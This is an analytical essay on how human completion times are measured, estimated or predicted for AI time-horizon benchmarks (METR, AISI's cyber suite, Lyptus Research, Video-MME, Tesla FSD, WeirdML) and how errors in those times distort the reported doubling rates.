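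The word "calibrated" and the budget both suggest that the professionals were timed on only some of the 291 tasks. In a breakdown published with the grant proposal *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters puts payments to the participating experts at about $10,000. At $100 an hour, this would buy 100 hours of work, too little for complete attempts at many tasks of several hours each. The study probably mixes human baselines with duration estimates that experts checked or adjusted, which is still a clear improvement on estimates by a software engineer and a language model. Joel Becker of METR, who has recommended grants to the group, commented on Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* that the group's baselines and time estimates were "reasonable (less common than you might think)".

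It is harder to tell whether the experts changed the times for the same tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the new study, lists a range of human times for each set of tasks. Five of these sets were also in Peters's first study.

| Set of tasks | Human times in 2025 | Human times in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (very short terminal tasks) | 1–30 seconds | 5 seconds–5.6 minutes |
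| NL2Bash (writing terminal commands) | 4 seconds–4 minutes | 9.5 seconds–18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' contest) | 10 seconds–10 minutes | 4.5–41 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university contest) | 2 minutes–6 hours | 35 minutes–6.8 hours |
| Cybench (professional contests) | 2 minutes–25 hours | 37 minutes–6.3 hours |

The lower end of every range went up, by a factor of nearly 20 for Cybench. The upper end rose for four of the sets but fell from 25 hours to about six for Cybench, the only one with first-solve times. One would expect this pattern if first-solve times are much too short for easy tasks and include idle time for the hardest ones.

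This evidence is weak, however. The 291 tasks are a selection, and leaving out the easiest and hardest Cybench tasks would narrow the range without changing any task's time. The summary's ranges may also omit extreme values. A convincing test would compare each task's old and new times, but no such comparison has turned up. So far, one can conclude only that the human times in the new study are generally longer, not that the professionals judged the same tasks to take longer.

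The change in the horizons is consistent with longer human times. If the six-minute horizon of mid-2025 had kept doubling every five months, it would have reached about 20 minutes by early 2026, but the new study found one roughly ten times as long. The horizons of older models rose even more. Projecting the first study's trend back to 2019 puts GPT-2's horizon well below a second, whereas the new study's chart starts at 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The doubling time since 2019 went from about five months to nearly ten. Raising the human times of short tasks by more than those of long ones would lengthen the doubling time in this way.

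But the two studies differed in more than their human times. The first let models use their tools at most 15 or 25 times per contest task, while the second limited them to two million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The second also used different tasks and newer models. Scoring the same AI runs against both sets of human times would take little work and would show how much of the change in results came from the times.

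The token budget alone can change a horizon considerably. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had ten million tokens instead of two million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that is about ten months of progress. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* notes that the researchers reran only the tasks the model had failed. The rerun could therefore only raise the model's score, which biases the larger figure somewhat upward.

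By July 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy. *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum*, an attendee's account, describes a later Lyptus note in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 80.7% of the tasks with two million tokens, for a horizon of 5.1 hours. When the researchers retried the failures with up to 50 million tokens, the success rate rose to 92.4%, and the fitted horizon exceeded 12 hours, the limit up to which they consider the dataset reliable. Measuring stronger models would require longer tasks, which are expensive to time. Peters, in a comment on the Lyptus Research funding page, says a typical security engagement with two professionals costs about $30,000 a week. Estimating human times is much cheaper, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute relies on such estimates for its own cyber tasks.

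## Human times estimated by experts and from difficulty labels

An expert can estimate in a few minutes how long a task would take, even if doing it would take days. Many benchmarks already label each task, for example as "easy" or "hard". Using these labels takes even less effort, but they only rank the tasks, so somebody has to decide how many minutes each level represents. Both methods replace measurement with judgement, so the results depend on who made the judgement and which kind of worker they had in mind.

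### From "easy" and "hard" to minutes

METR based its times for LiveCodeBench's three difficulty levels on Kwa's own practice. The benchmark consists mostly of problems from LeetCode and AtCoder, two programming websites, and Kwa had worked through LeetCode problems while preparing for job interviews. METR explains that his median times then were roughly 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium ones and 40 for hard ones. A range from half to twice each figure gives 4 to 16 minutes for easy problems, 10 to 40 for medium ones and 20 to 80 for hard ones. These ranges overlap, so some easy problems can take longer than some medium ones.

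MATH problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and Kwa used a simple app to time himself on problems from the benchmark's training set until he had four examples at each level. He used no calculator or other tools, in keeping with contest rules, and got 24 of 28 problems right. METR then assumed that the times within each level follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and raised them to allow for Kwa's failures at that level. Over all 28 problems the correction is about 17%, much smaller than the tenfold increase for the last AIME question.

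Four problems give only a rough estimate of a level's average time. If times within a level varied only as much as different people's times on one METR task, the average of four would be within a factor of about 1.65 of its true value 80% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because the problems in a level also differ from each other.

All these times also depend on one person's speed. Three times in high school, Kwa took the invitation-only olympiad exams that follow the AIME, so he is probably faster at contest mathematics than most professionals. If he is twice as fast as the person METR has in mind, every time for MATH is half what it should be, and the MATH horizon looks half as long as it should when compared with horizons in other fields.

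### Why a 40-fold gap is a warning

LiveCodeBench has METR's usual slope only if hard problems take about 40 times as long as easy ones, not five times as long, as in Kwa's figures. This suggests something is wrong with the human times. If easy problems take eight minutes, a typical hard one would take more than five hours at a 40-fold gap.

The labels could explain some of the gap. METR notes that newer versions of LiveCodeBench may include more problems from Codeforces, a contest website whose problems are much harder. That would raise the typical time for a hard problem above 40 minutes, but almost certainly not to five hours.

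METR suspects instead that hard problems are harder in ways other than being longer. This is plausible for contest problems, which often depend on a single idea. Someone who sees the idea may finish in 40 minutes, while someone who doesn't may still be stuck the next day. A typical solving time doesn't reflect this difference if it excludes people who never solve the problem.

Adjusting for failure might therefore close the gap. METR makes this correction for MATH, OSWorld and Mock AIME, but not for LiveCodeBench. Suppose people solve 98% of easy problems and 12% of hard ones, close to the chances METR assumed for the first and last AIME questions. The success-adjusted durations are then 8.2 minutes and about 5.6 hours, a 40-fold difference. Nobody has published the success rates needed to check this, and the comparison isn't quite fair, because METR's usual slope comes from times without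 this correction. Still, the steep slope may be due more to how METR defined human time than to anything peculiar about AI programmers.

As with Mock AIME, the wider range of times would also make progress look faster, in this case by a factor of 2.3.

### Experts' estimates for individual tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software fixes that OpenAI had programmers screen for quality and sort into four time bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. These bands are closer to durations than labels such as "easy" or "hard", but the lowest has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. Converting the bands to single times therefore requires choosing the missing limits. The midpoint of the lowest band on a logarithmic scale is about 4 minutes if the shortest fixes take one minute, and nearly 9 if they take five.

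A more serious difficulty is that the annotators estimated the time for an engineer who already knows the code, not for METR's capable newcomer. If newcomers are 5 to 18 times slower, as contractors were on METR's own projects, a 30-minute fix, in the middle of the second band, could take them two and a half to nine hours.

No single factor would correct for this, because part of the time it takes to learn unfamiliar code is fixed, and that part makes up more of a short task than of a long one. Suppose a maintainer needs 5 minutes for one fix and two hours for another, and a newcomer needs an extra hour for each. The harder fix takes the maintainer 24 times as long as the easier one, but it takes the newcomer less than three times as long (three hours instead of 65 minutes). If AI progresses from the easier fix to the harder one, its time horizon doubles 4.6 times by the maintainer's times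 but only 1.5 times by the newcomer's. So estimates for people who know the code can make progress look several times too fast, even if every estimate is right.

Each GPQA Diamond question has time annotations from two experts, and METR uses their mean. Averaging reduces the random error, but the questions have a narrow range of lengths, which METR gives as one reason why the relationship between human time and AI success is so noisy on this benchmark. If the true times run from 10 to 40 minutes, a threefold error moves a question most of the way across the range, which tends to flatten the fitted curve. The same error hardly changes a task's place in METR's software suite, where lengths run from seconds to more than a day.

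### Cyber tasks with both measured and estimated times

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses timed attempts by human experts for more than a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite and experts' estimates for the rest. The suite tests skills such as attacking websites and working out how a program functions from its compiled code. AISI warns that the experts' estimates could be too high or too low. It reports 80% horizons and limits each AI model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 80 minutes at the typical slope on METR's tasks.

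In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

For models this strong, the longest tasks largely determine the horizon. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours, and AISI has few human baselines for these six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it also solved the sixth after AISI removed the limit. When a model never fails, its results give only a lower limit for its horizon, and this limit depends directly on the human times. If the experts overestimated a 12-hour task by a factor of two, solving it shows only that a model can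 do six hours' work.

AISI checked whether its trend before Mythos Preview depended on any single AI model by leaving out one at a time, and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check can't reveal errors in the human times, because every model's horizon is calculated from the same human times. Comparing results with other groups is a better test. Lyptus Research, with its own tasks and experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024, and AISI calculates 4.2 months for METR's software tasks since late 2024, at 80% reliability. The agreement is reassuring unless experts everywhere make the same mistake, such as overestimating how long the longer tasks take.

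### How close estimates come to measured times

METR's researchers estimated the length of some tasks before they had successful baselines for them. In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR used these tasks to measure how accurate the estimates were. He found that 80% of them fell within about a factor of four of the task's "true" length, which he inferred from the baselines. The corresponding factor for a single timed attempt is about three.

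By this measure, an expert's estimate is not much worse than timing one person. Barry models both kinds of error as bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1.05 natural-log units for estimates and 0.78 for single attempts. Under this model, it takes 1.8 independent estimates to match the accuracy of one timed attempt. METR's procedure has an advantage mainly because it times several people. The average of three attempts falls within a factor of 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. For tasks that take several days, where each attempt costs thousands of dollars, asking a few experts separately may be a reasonable substitute.

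However, Barry could only check estimates for tasks that somebody eventually completed. METR also needs estimates for tasks that people attempted and failed, and nobody knows whether these are equally accurate. They matter more as METR adds long tasks. When it enlarged its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with baselines fell from six to five. METR also revised the human times for 26 of the 155 older tasks it kept.

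*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how METR estimated the length of a task the contributor had written, which had an easy and a hard version. None of METR's timed professionals completed the task, and METR's main evidence for its length was the hours reported by a playtester, whom the contributor had to recruit. METR's dataset listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

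Random error could explain a reversal like this. If the errors are as large as Barry found and independent of each other, two tasks of different lengths will end up in the wrong order this often:

| True difference in length | Two estimates | Two single timed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 32% | 26% |
| Fivefold | 14% | 7% |
| Tenfold | 6% | 2% |

When the hard version of a task takes twice as long as the easy one, the estimates will be in the wrong order about one time in three. But these were two versions of the same task, and someone estimating both together should get the order right. The reversal suggests that nobody compared the two estimates.

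Random errors also make the tasks with the highest estimates look longer than they are, because a disproportionate number of those estimates are too high. Suppose true task lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 2 natural-log units. With errors of the size Barry found, the best guess for the true length of a task estimated at 16 hours is about 7.6 hours.

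Barry tested how much such overestimates could matter by treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10–15%, and some remained above eight hours. The long horizons therefore don't depend on greatly exaggerated times for a few tasks. However, the test would not detect smaller exaggerations in estimates under eight hours, such as six hours for a task that takes two.

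### Errors that lean in one direction

The HCAST contributor's other complaint was that METR paid both the contributor and the playtester more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor vouches for the honesty of both, but anyone who did cheat under this rule would make the task look longer. Random errors partly cancel when a benchmark has many tasks, but errors in the same direction don't.

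In a reanalysis of METR's horizons, ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people, however, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Collecting more estimates from the same kind of expert would reduce the uncertainty but would not correct a systematic error.

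A bias that changes with task length also distorts the trend. The HCAST contributor thinks METR's original suite had this problem because baseline times were too short and estimated times too long. The people METR timed could give up on a task that was going badly, and mostly had to stop after eight hours. Only successful attempts counted toward a task's length. If a task typically takes eight hours and people's times vary as much as Barry found, only the faster half finish before the cutoff, and their average is about 4.3 hours.

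Estimates were more common for the hardest tasks, where the payment rule may have pushed those estimates up. If METR listed a one-hour task at 48 minutes and a ten-hour task at 20 hours, a tenfold difference would become 25-fold. A true doubling time of six months would then appear to be 4.3 months.

The contributor tested part of this by repeating METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, and was surprised that the trend barely changed. Both versions projected that AI models would complete month-long tasks before 2030. One explanation is that METR's researchers had corrected the reported hours well. Another is that most of the estimated tasks were so hard that no AI model solved them. A model with a one-hour horizon will fail a task whether it takes 10 hours or 18, so an error in the estimate hardly affects the fit. The contributor warned that this might not hold for the next year's models.

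In early 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, in the range where most of the human times are estimates. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the figure literally, since the suite has few very long tasks and more of their human times are guesses than for shorter tasks. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, even though METR calculates such intervals as if the human times were exact.

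The bias could also go the other way. If METR tended to give its hardest tasks to its most capable people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. This would make the range of task lengths too narrow and AI progress look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler considers this the only bias that could change the doubling time but can't be tested with the available data, and has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

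## Human times read from video length, recordings, distance and price

Some tasks come with a number that is a duration or converts easily into one, such as the length of a video, the running time of a recorded demonstration, the distance of a car journey or the price of a freelance job. Using this number as the human time avoids timing people or asking experts, and it gives each task its own figure instead of one per difficulty level. But nobody produced these numbers to show how long a task takes a person, and some have little connection with either human time or difficulty for AI models.

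### Long videos are not long tasks

METR's cross-domain study used the length of the video as the human time for each Video-MME question. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) has 900 videos in three groups (under 2 minutes, 4 to 15 minutes and 30 to 60 minutes), with three four-option questions per video. If length were a good measure of difficulty, accuracy would fall steeply from one group to the next.

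Other benchmarks allow the same check. *Visual Context Window Extension* (2024) gives results for LongVideoBench, whose videos last from 8 seconds to an hour. *CG-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses videos of 10 to 80 minutes. The videos in LVBench average more than an hour, so *WorldMM* (2025), a paper on AI memory for long videos, instead groups the questions by how much footage one must see to answer them. *Keep It Simple* (2026) lists GPT-5's scores for these groups.

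| Benchmark and AI model | What varies | Accuracy, shortest group | Accuracy, longest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Video length, from under 2 minutes to 30–60 minutes | 81.7% | 67.4% |
| LongVideoBench, LLaVA-Next-Video-34B | Video length, from 8–15 seconds to as much as an hour | 57.6% | 45.9% |
| CG-Bench, GPT-4o | Video length, from 10–20 minutes to over an hour | 55.6% | 49.4% |
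| LVBench, GPT-5 | Footage needed, from under 30 seconds to over 5 minutes | 59.1% | 69.1% |

The declines in the first three rows are small for such large differences in length. The long videos in Video-MME are about 30 times as long as the short ones. With METR's usual slope of 0.6 per doubling, Gemini's accuracy would have dropped to about 35%, close to the 25% it could get by guessing. When Fu and colleagues added subtitles, the drop shrank from 14 points to 7. Even these small declines may not be due to length, because the short videos mostly come with questions about recognising things and the long ones with questions about the order of events. METR notes that on LongVideoBench, AI models usually do worse on videos of 8 to 15 seconds than on videos of 15 to 60 seconds.

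On LVBench, GPT-5 did better when the answer depended on more footage. It received frames taken at even intervals, and a few seconds of relevant footage can easily fall between two frames. The method in *Keep It Simple* divides the video into 30-second clips and searches for the relevant ones. With this method, GPT-5 scored 72.1% on the questions that need the least footage and 69.1% on those that need the most. Its better performance on long-footage questions therefore came largely from how it received the video.

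Long videos might also look easy because most of the footage is irrelevant. METR tested this explanation on CG-Bench, whose annotators marked the segments needed to answer each question. The videos average 27 minutes, but the marked segments average 19 seconds. METR ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the benchmark's 3,000 questions and compared its success rate with the length of the relevant footage. Each doubling of that length was associated with a drop of 0.87 percentage points in the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.06-point drop to a 0.32-point rise. The interval includes zero, so there may be no relationship.

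The result also rules out a strong relationship. GPT-4o-mini answered 48.7% of the questions correctly. At that score, a fall of 0.0087 corresponds to a slope of about 0.04 per doubling in the logistic model, allowing for guesses among about seven options. The steepest slope within the confidence interval is about 0.10, well below METR's cut-off of 0.25.

It isn't clear how much of each video METR showed the model. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini scored 48.3% when given only the relevant segments and 33.4% when given the whole video. METR's 48.7% is much closer to the first figure. If METR's run used only the relevant segments, it shows that longer segments are no harder to understand, but not whether they are easier or harder to find. The match could be a coincidence, since Chen and colleagues' scores for GPT-4o on whole videos range from 45.2% to 53.9% in different parts of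 the paper.

### Why footage doesn't add difficulty

METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning. A question usually depends on a few moments in the video, so finding out who won a race takes the same steps in a ten-minute video as in an hour-long one. But a longer programming task usually has more steps, and each is another chance to fail. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps in a row 60% of the time, but forty only 13% of the time.

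Video length is a poor guide to human time too, because a person with a video player can skip ahead. For a sample of their videos, Fu and colleagues measured the least footage that would convince a viewer of the right answer. It averaged 29 seconds for short videos, 2 minutes 40 seconds for medium ones and 16 minutes for long ones, which is 28% to 41% of the video length, depending on the group. Using these figures instead of video length would shorten the human times by a similar factor in every group, so the slope would stay about as flat.

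The share varies much more between benchmarks. *VideoOdyssey* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an average question requires 6 minutes of continuous viewing on Video-MME, where videos average 17 minutes, but 0.3 minutes on CG-Bench, where they average 27 minutes. Measuring by video length would therefore rank CG-Bench's tasks as longer, although they require about one-twentieth as much viewing.

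Some questions do require watching the whole video. He and colleagues give the example of counting how often a man appears in a surveillance recording, which also requires checking that the man is absent the rest of the time. They designed their benchmark around such questions and report that AI models are highly sensitive to how much continuous viewing a question requires. But difficulty doesn't simply increase with viewing time. They found that models were weak on very long stretches and also on very short ones, where they missed fine details.

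*Moment-Video* (2026) suggests that accuracy can also fall steeply as videos get longer when a model has to find one brief event. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 41% of such questions correctly on videos of 5 to 10 seconds, 29% on videos of 20 to 60 seconds, and 5% on videos of three minutes or more. The last group is small, and its score of 4.76% is what one right answer out of 21 would give.

Some of the effect of length may come from how researchers supply video to AI models. Chen and colleagues gave the leading models 128 frames per video, or about one every 13 seconds for a video of average length. People who saw only 128 frames scored 59.9% on a sample of the questions, whereas people who could watch the whole video scored 90.3% on the benchmark. When the number of frames is fixed, longer videos have larger gaps between frames, so a model's accuracy can fall even if a person would need no more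 time to answer the question.

### Recordings of somebody doing the task

The length of a recording is a better source of human times when the recording shows a person doing the task, because that is how long the person took. But it matters whether the person already knew the steps.

Someone who demonstrates a familiar task doesn't have to work out what the instructions mean, look for the right menu, recover from wrong turns or decide whether the result is correct. The recording also omits everyone who would have failed. *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark of web tasks that involve images, shows how much time a demonstration can leave out. The students tested on it weren't given tasks they had written themselves, and they often searched for a particular post for 5 to 10 minutes and then gave up. Somebody who knew where the post was could have demonstrated the task in seconds.

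Rehearsal shortens some tasks much more than others. Changing a well-hidden setting might take 10 seconds to demonstrate but five minutes to work out, while filling in a long form takes five minutes either way. The form therefore takes 30 times as long as the setting to demonstrate, although a newcomer needs about five minutes for each. Errors like this can put tasks in the wrong order, which weakens the relationship between human time and AI success.

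METR's times for OSWorld don't have this problem. METR calls them "demo lengths", but they are close to human baselines because the people timed were computer science students who had basic software skills and hadn't seen the tasks or the software before (*OSWorld*, 2024). The median time was 112 seconds, and some tasks took 15 minutes or more.

METR's correction for failure raises the human time for every OSWorld task by 38%. People probably fail more often on the harder tasks, which a uniform correction ignores. If the students succeeded on 95% of one group of tasks and 40% of another, the correction should multiply the second group's times by a factor 2.4 times as large as the first's. As with Mock AIME, correcting each group separately would widen the range of human times and make AI progress look faster.

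For WebArena, METR took the human times from public traces, which are logs of people's actions on each page. *WebArena* (2023) reports that five graduate students did 170 tasks, one from each of 170 templates, in an average of 110 seconds per task. *OSWorld* later reported a median of 35 seconds for students on 100 WebArena tasks. The two figures may be consistent, because a few slow tasks raise an average much more than a median. If task times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the figures match when 80% of tasks are within about a factor of seven of the median.

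The 170 recordings cover only about a fifth of WebArena's 812 tasks, and the time for one task may not suit others from the same template. *WebArena* gives the example of a template used both for copying one named code repository and for copying all of a company's repositories, which requires many more repetitions.

Even accurate human times may not predict where AI models fail. METR quotes the OSWorld team's finding that more than 75% of 550 failed attempts involved inaccurate mouse clicks. For those early models, difficulty may have depended more on the number of clicks than on how long a person would take. Looking for a menu might add two minutes to the human time but only one click to the task.

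METR assumed that the human time for each of 18 RLBench tasks was the length of its demonstration. But James, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *RLBench*, generated the demonstrations with software that plans a simulated robot arm's path through points set by the task's designer. The tasks range from reaching for a target to opening an oven and putting a tray inside. The length of each demonstration depends on how far and how fast the arm moves, and a person might do the same task several times faster. If people were faster by the same factor on every task, the doubling time would still be right, but no one has timed people on these tasks to check.

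### From miles between disengagements to minutes

METR had to convert distances into times for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. The data come from a website that combines surveys with records from two tracking apps. The website lists the average distance between disengagements, which occur when the system stops driving and a person takes over. METR counts an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on a one-hour task.

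METR assumes speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and gives city and highway miles equal weight. Suppose a car averages 100 miles between disengagements. The 50 city miles take 100 minutes and the 50 highway miles take 50 minutes, so the average time between disengagements is 150 minutes.

The 50% horizon is shorter than this average. If a disengagement is equally likely in every minute of driving, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is

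p = e^(−t/k)

where k is the average time between disengagements. Setting p to one half gives

t = k · ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

In the example, the 50% horizon is 104 minutes. The constant failure rate determines the whole curve, so we don't need to assume a slope. The 80% horizon is 0.22k, or 33 minutes, about a third of the 50% horizon. With the logistic model and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the 80% horizon would be about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

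METR found a doubling time of about 20 months, which the assumed speeds hardly affect because the same speeds apply to every version of the system. The assumption of a constant failure rate is more doubtful, because some roads are much harder than others. Suppose half of all stretches between disengagements are on hard roads and average 10 minutes, while the other half are on easy roads and average 190. The overall average is 100 minutes, so the formula gives a horizon of 69 minutes, but half of the stretches would end within about 22.

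METR also warns that people may use the system only in conditions they know it can handle. Suppose the car needs help every 200 miles on easy roads and every 20 miles on hard ones. If it drove equal miles on both, it would average 36 miles between disengagements. If drivers favored easy roads for 90% of its miles, the average would rise to 105. METR's equal weighting of city and highway miles corrects for only part of this, because drivers can also avoid bad weather or difficult junctions.

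Selective use can make an improvement look like a decline. If a new version is twice as good on both kinds of road, but drivers trust it more and start using it equally on both, the average falls from 105 miles to 73. The reported trend combines changes in the system with changes in where people use it. Drivers who take over out of caution, before the car has made a mistake, make the estimated horizon too short.

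The data also cover only Tesla. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed for the same calculation.

### Freelance prices

METR tested whether price could substitute for job length on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, since clients usually pay more for more work. It found no significant relationship between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR because the benchmark tests skills similar to those in HCAST and SWE-bench Verified, where longer tasks are harder for AI models.

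Price also depends on things other than time. A $500 job is ten hours of work at $50 an hour but four hours at $125, and a client may pay extra for urgent work or misjudge how much there is to do. The result for o1 doesn't show whether price is a poor guide to human time or human time is a poor guide to difficulty on these jobs. Separating the two would require records of how long the freelancers worked. METR concluded that a "task value horizon" in dollars would probably be meaningless and suggested reporting how much money a model earns or its plain success rate instead.

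### Testing a proxy

A number can stand in for human time only if it predicts both how long people take and how often AI models fail. To check the first, researchers have to time people on at least a sample of the tasks. Checking the second takes less work, because it requires only an AI model's result on each task. For CG-Bench, METR checked the second with one run of a small model.

If a proxy predicts human time but not AI failure, the AI's success curve is nearly flat and the horizon is mostly extrapolation. Success may instead fall clearly as the proxy increases, but if the proxy doesn't predict human time, the horizon is in the wrong unit. For example, if OSWorld failures depend mainly on clicking, researchers could calculate a horizon of 20 clicks, but they couldn't convert it into minutes without knowing how long people take between clicks.

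Passing both tests is still not enough. The total time for a thousand one-hour mathematics problems predicts both human time and AI failure, since even a model that solves 99.9% of such problems would get all thousand right only 37% of the time. But under METR's rule about work that people could share, the set does not count as a long task. METR applies the same rule to searching ten million words of text for specific information. Epoch AI points out that AI systems can already quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. Counting the reading time would give these systems horizons of several days just for searching text.

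METR (2026) describes a time horizon as a measure of "serial human labor", meaning work whose steps must be done in order. Driving only partly fits this description. Several people can't drive different parts of one journey at the same time, but each mile requires much the same skills as the last and little memory of it. A two-hour driving horizon therefore mainly reflects how rarely the car needs help, while a two-hour software horizon also reflects a model's ability to build on its earlier work.

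## Human times predicted by language models

A language model can cheaply predict how long a person would need for a task by reading its description. Peters used a model to help with part of his 2025 security study. By 2026, other researchers were calculating time horizons entirely from such predictions.

### The WeirdML study

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one of them, each sample is a cloud of 512 points, some of which trace a shape, and the AI model has to write a program that learns to recognise the shape. The benchmark's author couldn't afford to time people, and in early 2026 instead asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 how long a median AI researcher would take to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each problem. This turned each problem into five tasks of increasing length, 85 in all.

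The prompt described the imaginary researcher as someone who knows the standard tools but not the problem, works alone without AI, and may submit only five programs for scoring. It also included programs that AI models had written for the problem, with their scores.

The author then fitted a logistic curve to the results of each of ten successive leading AI models. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It doubled every 4.8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. The author calculated this interval by repeatedly resampling the 17 problems, so it accounts for the choice of problems but not for errors that all four predicting models share.

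The four models' predictions for the same task sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, with Claude Opus 4.5 usually at the low end. Before seeing the predictions, the author had guessed the times for three of the problems. These guesses were lower than the models' figures by a factor of three at the 25% threshold and a factor of eight at the 95% threshold. The author is fairly sure the models' highest figures are too high, because someone with weeks or months to spend could label the data by hand or work out how the benchmark's maker had generated it.

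But the author's guesses aren't measurements either, and people who design tasks can underestimate how long they take. A finance professional who helped design the tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, estimated an average of 12.5 hours each. The analysts who did them took more than 18, partly because they had to follow an unfamiliar marking scheme. An error of that size would explain only a small part of an eightfold gap, so the WeirdML predictions are probably still too high, though perhaps by less than the author thinks.

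Scaling all the predictions down to match the three sets of guesses reduced the horizons by a factor of three to eight. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to roughly 5 to 13 hours, similar to METR's estimate of about 12 hours, though the author thinks this is probably a coincidence. The doubling time changed much less, to 5.7 months (4.4 to 6.8).

The doubling time changed only because the correction was larger for the high thresholds, which matter most for the strongest models. The original horizons grew 95-fold in 32 months. If GPT-4's horizon is three times too long and Claude Opus 4.6's is eight times too long, the real growth is 36-fold, and the doubling time is 6.2 months.

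### Equal predicted times, unequal difficulty

If predicted human time measures difficulty for AI models, a ten-hour task should be equally hard whether the ten hours go into reaching a 50% threshold on one problem or a 95% threshold on another. A test of this used GPT-5's results, with separate curves fitted to the low thresholds (25% and 50%), the middle one (70%) and the high ones (90% and 95%).

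The curves didn't match. GPT-5's horizon was shorter on the high thresholds than on the low ones, so high-threshold tasks were harder for it than low-threshold tasks of the same predicted length. Part of the gap could be a statistical artifact, because GPT-5 passed nearly all the tasks in one group and failed nearly all in the other, but the author thinks the underlying success rates also show a real difference.

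Longer human times for the high thresholds would bring the curves together, but the author's guesses imply that those times should be shorter, and using those guesses widened the gap. High scores may be hard for AI models for reasons other than length. A researcher may need one clever idea and little code to reach 95% on one problem, and a lot of routine code to reach 50% on another. Both could take the same time, but an AI model would have a large advantage on the second. The author would therefore not be surprised to see the same gap with real human times, in which case better predictions would not fix the measure.

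The prompt may also have contributed to the problem, because it included an instruction to give a very large time whenever a threshold seemed impossible or extremely unlikely to reach. A median researcher might work on a task for three days and then give up without reaching 95%, but the predicted time might be several months because success is so unlikely. Some of the WeirdML times are therefore closer to success-adjusted durations than to working times, and the mix probably varies by threshold.

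### Comparisons with people's times

WeirdML has no recorded human times to check predictions against, but many software teams log the hours they spend on each job. In 2025, Anthropic took 1,000 tickets (written requests for a fix or a feature) from open-source projects that had recorded both the developers' advance estimates and the actual times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only each ticket's title and description.

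Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers, who knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took. The gap was wider when the correlation was calculated on the logarithms of the times (0.46 against 0.67). Squaring these last two figures shows that Claude's estimates accounted for about 21% of the variation in log time and the developers' for about 45%. Claude's estimates tended to be too high overall. They also covered too narrow a range, because Claude overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones.

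Ten worked examples in the prompt made little difference. The correlation on logarithms rose to 0.48, while the rank correlation fell to 0.39. Examples helped somewhat more in *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026), which compared models' predictions with the effort scores that development teams assign to their tickets. DeepSeek's average correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.45, and examples covering a wide range of scores generally worked better than examples of the most common scores. However, effort scores are the teams' own judgements rather than hours.

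*BRIDGE* compares its method with predictions from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On SWE-bench Verified, both models' predictions fell into a narrow range and did little to separate the longer time bands, even though the prompt listed reference points with almost the same boundaries as the bands. The prompt also included an instruction to "err slightly toward higher estimates" when uncertain, which partly explains any general overestimate on this benchmark.

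On Cybench, the same two models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently predicted times longer than the first-solve times. The prompt limits what either result shows about the models' accuracy. It included each task's difficulty label, which reveals much of the order. It also specified an experienced person working alone, whereas first-solve times come from the fastest team in a contest, so even a perfect prediction of the typical time could be several times the first-solve time.

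Models estimate human times better when they can see the finished work. METR (2026) gave GPT-5 condensed records of METR staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and asked how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. For 34 sessions, METR also had estimates from its staff. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff estimates, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.83.

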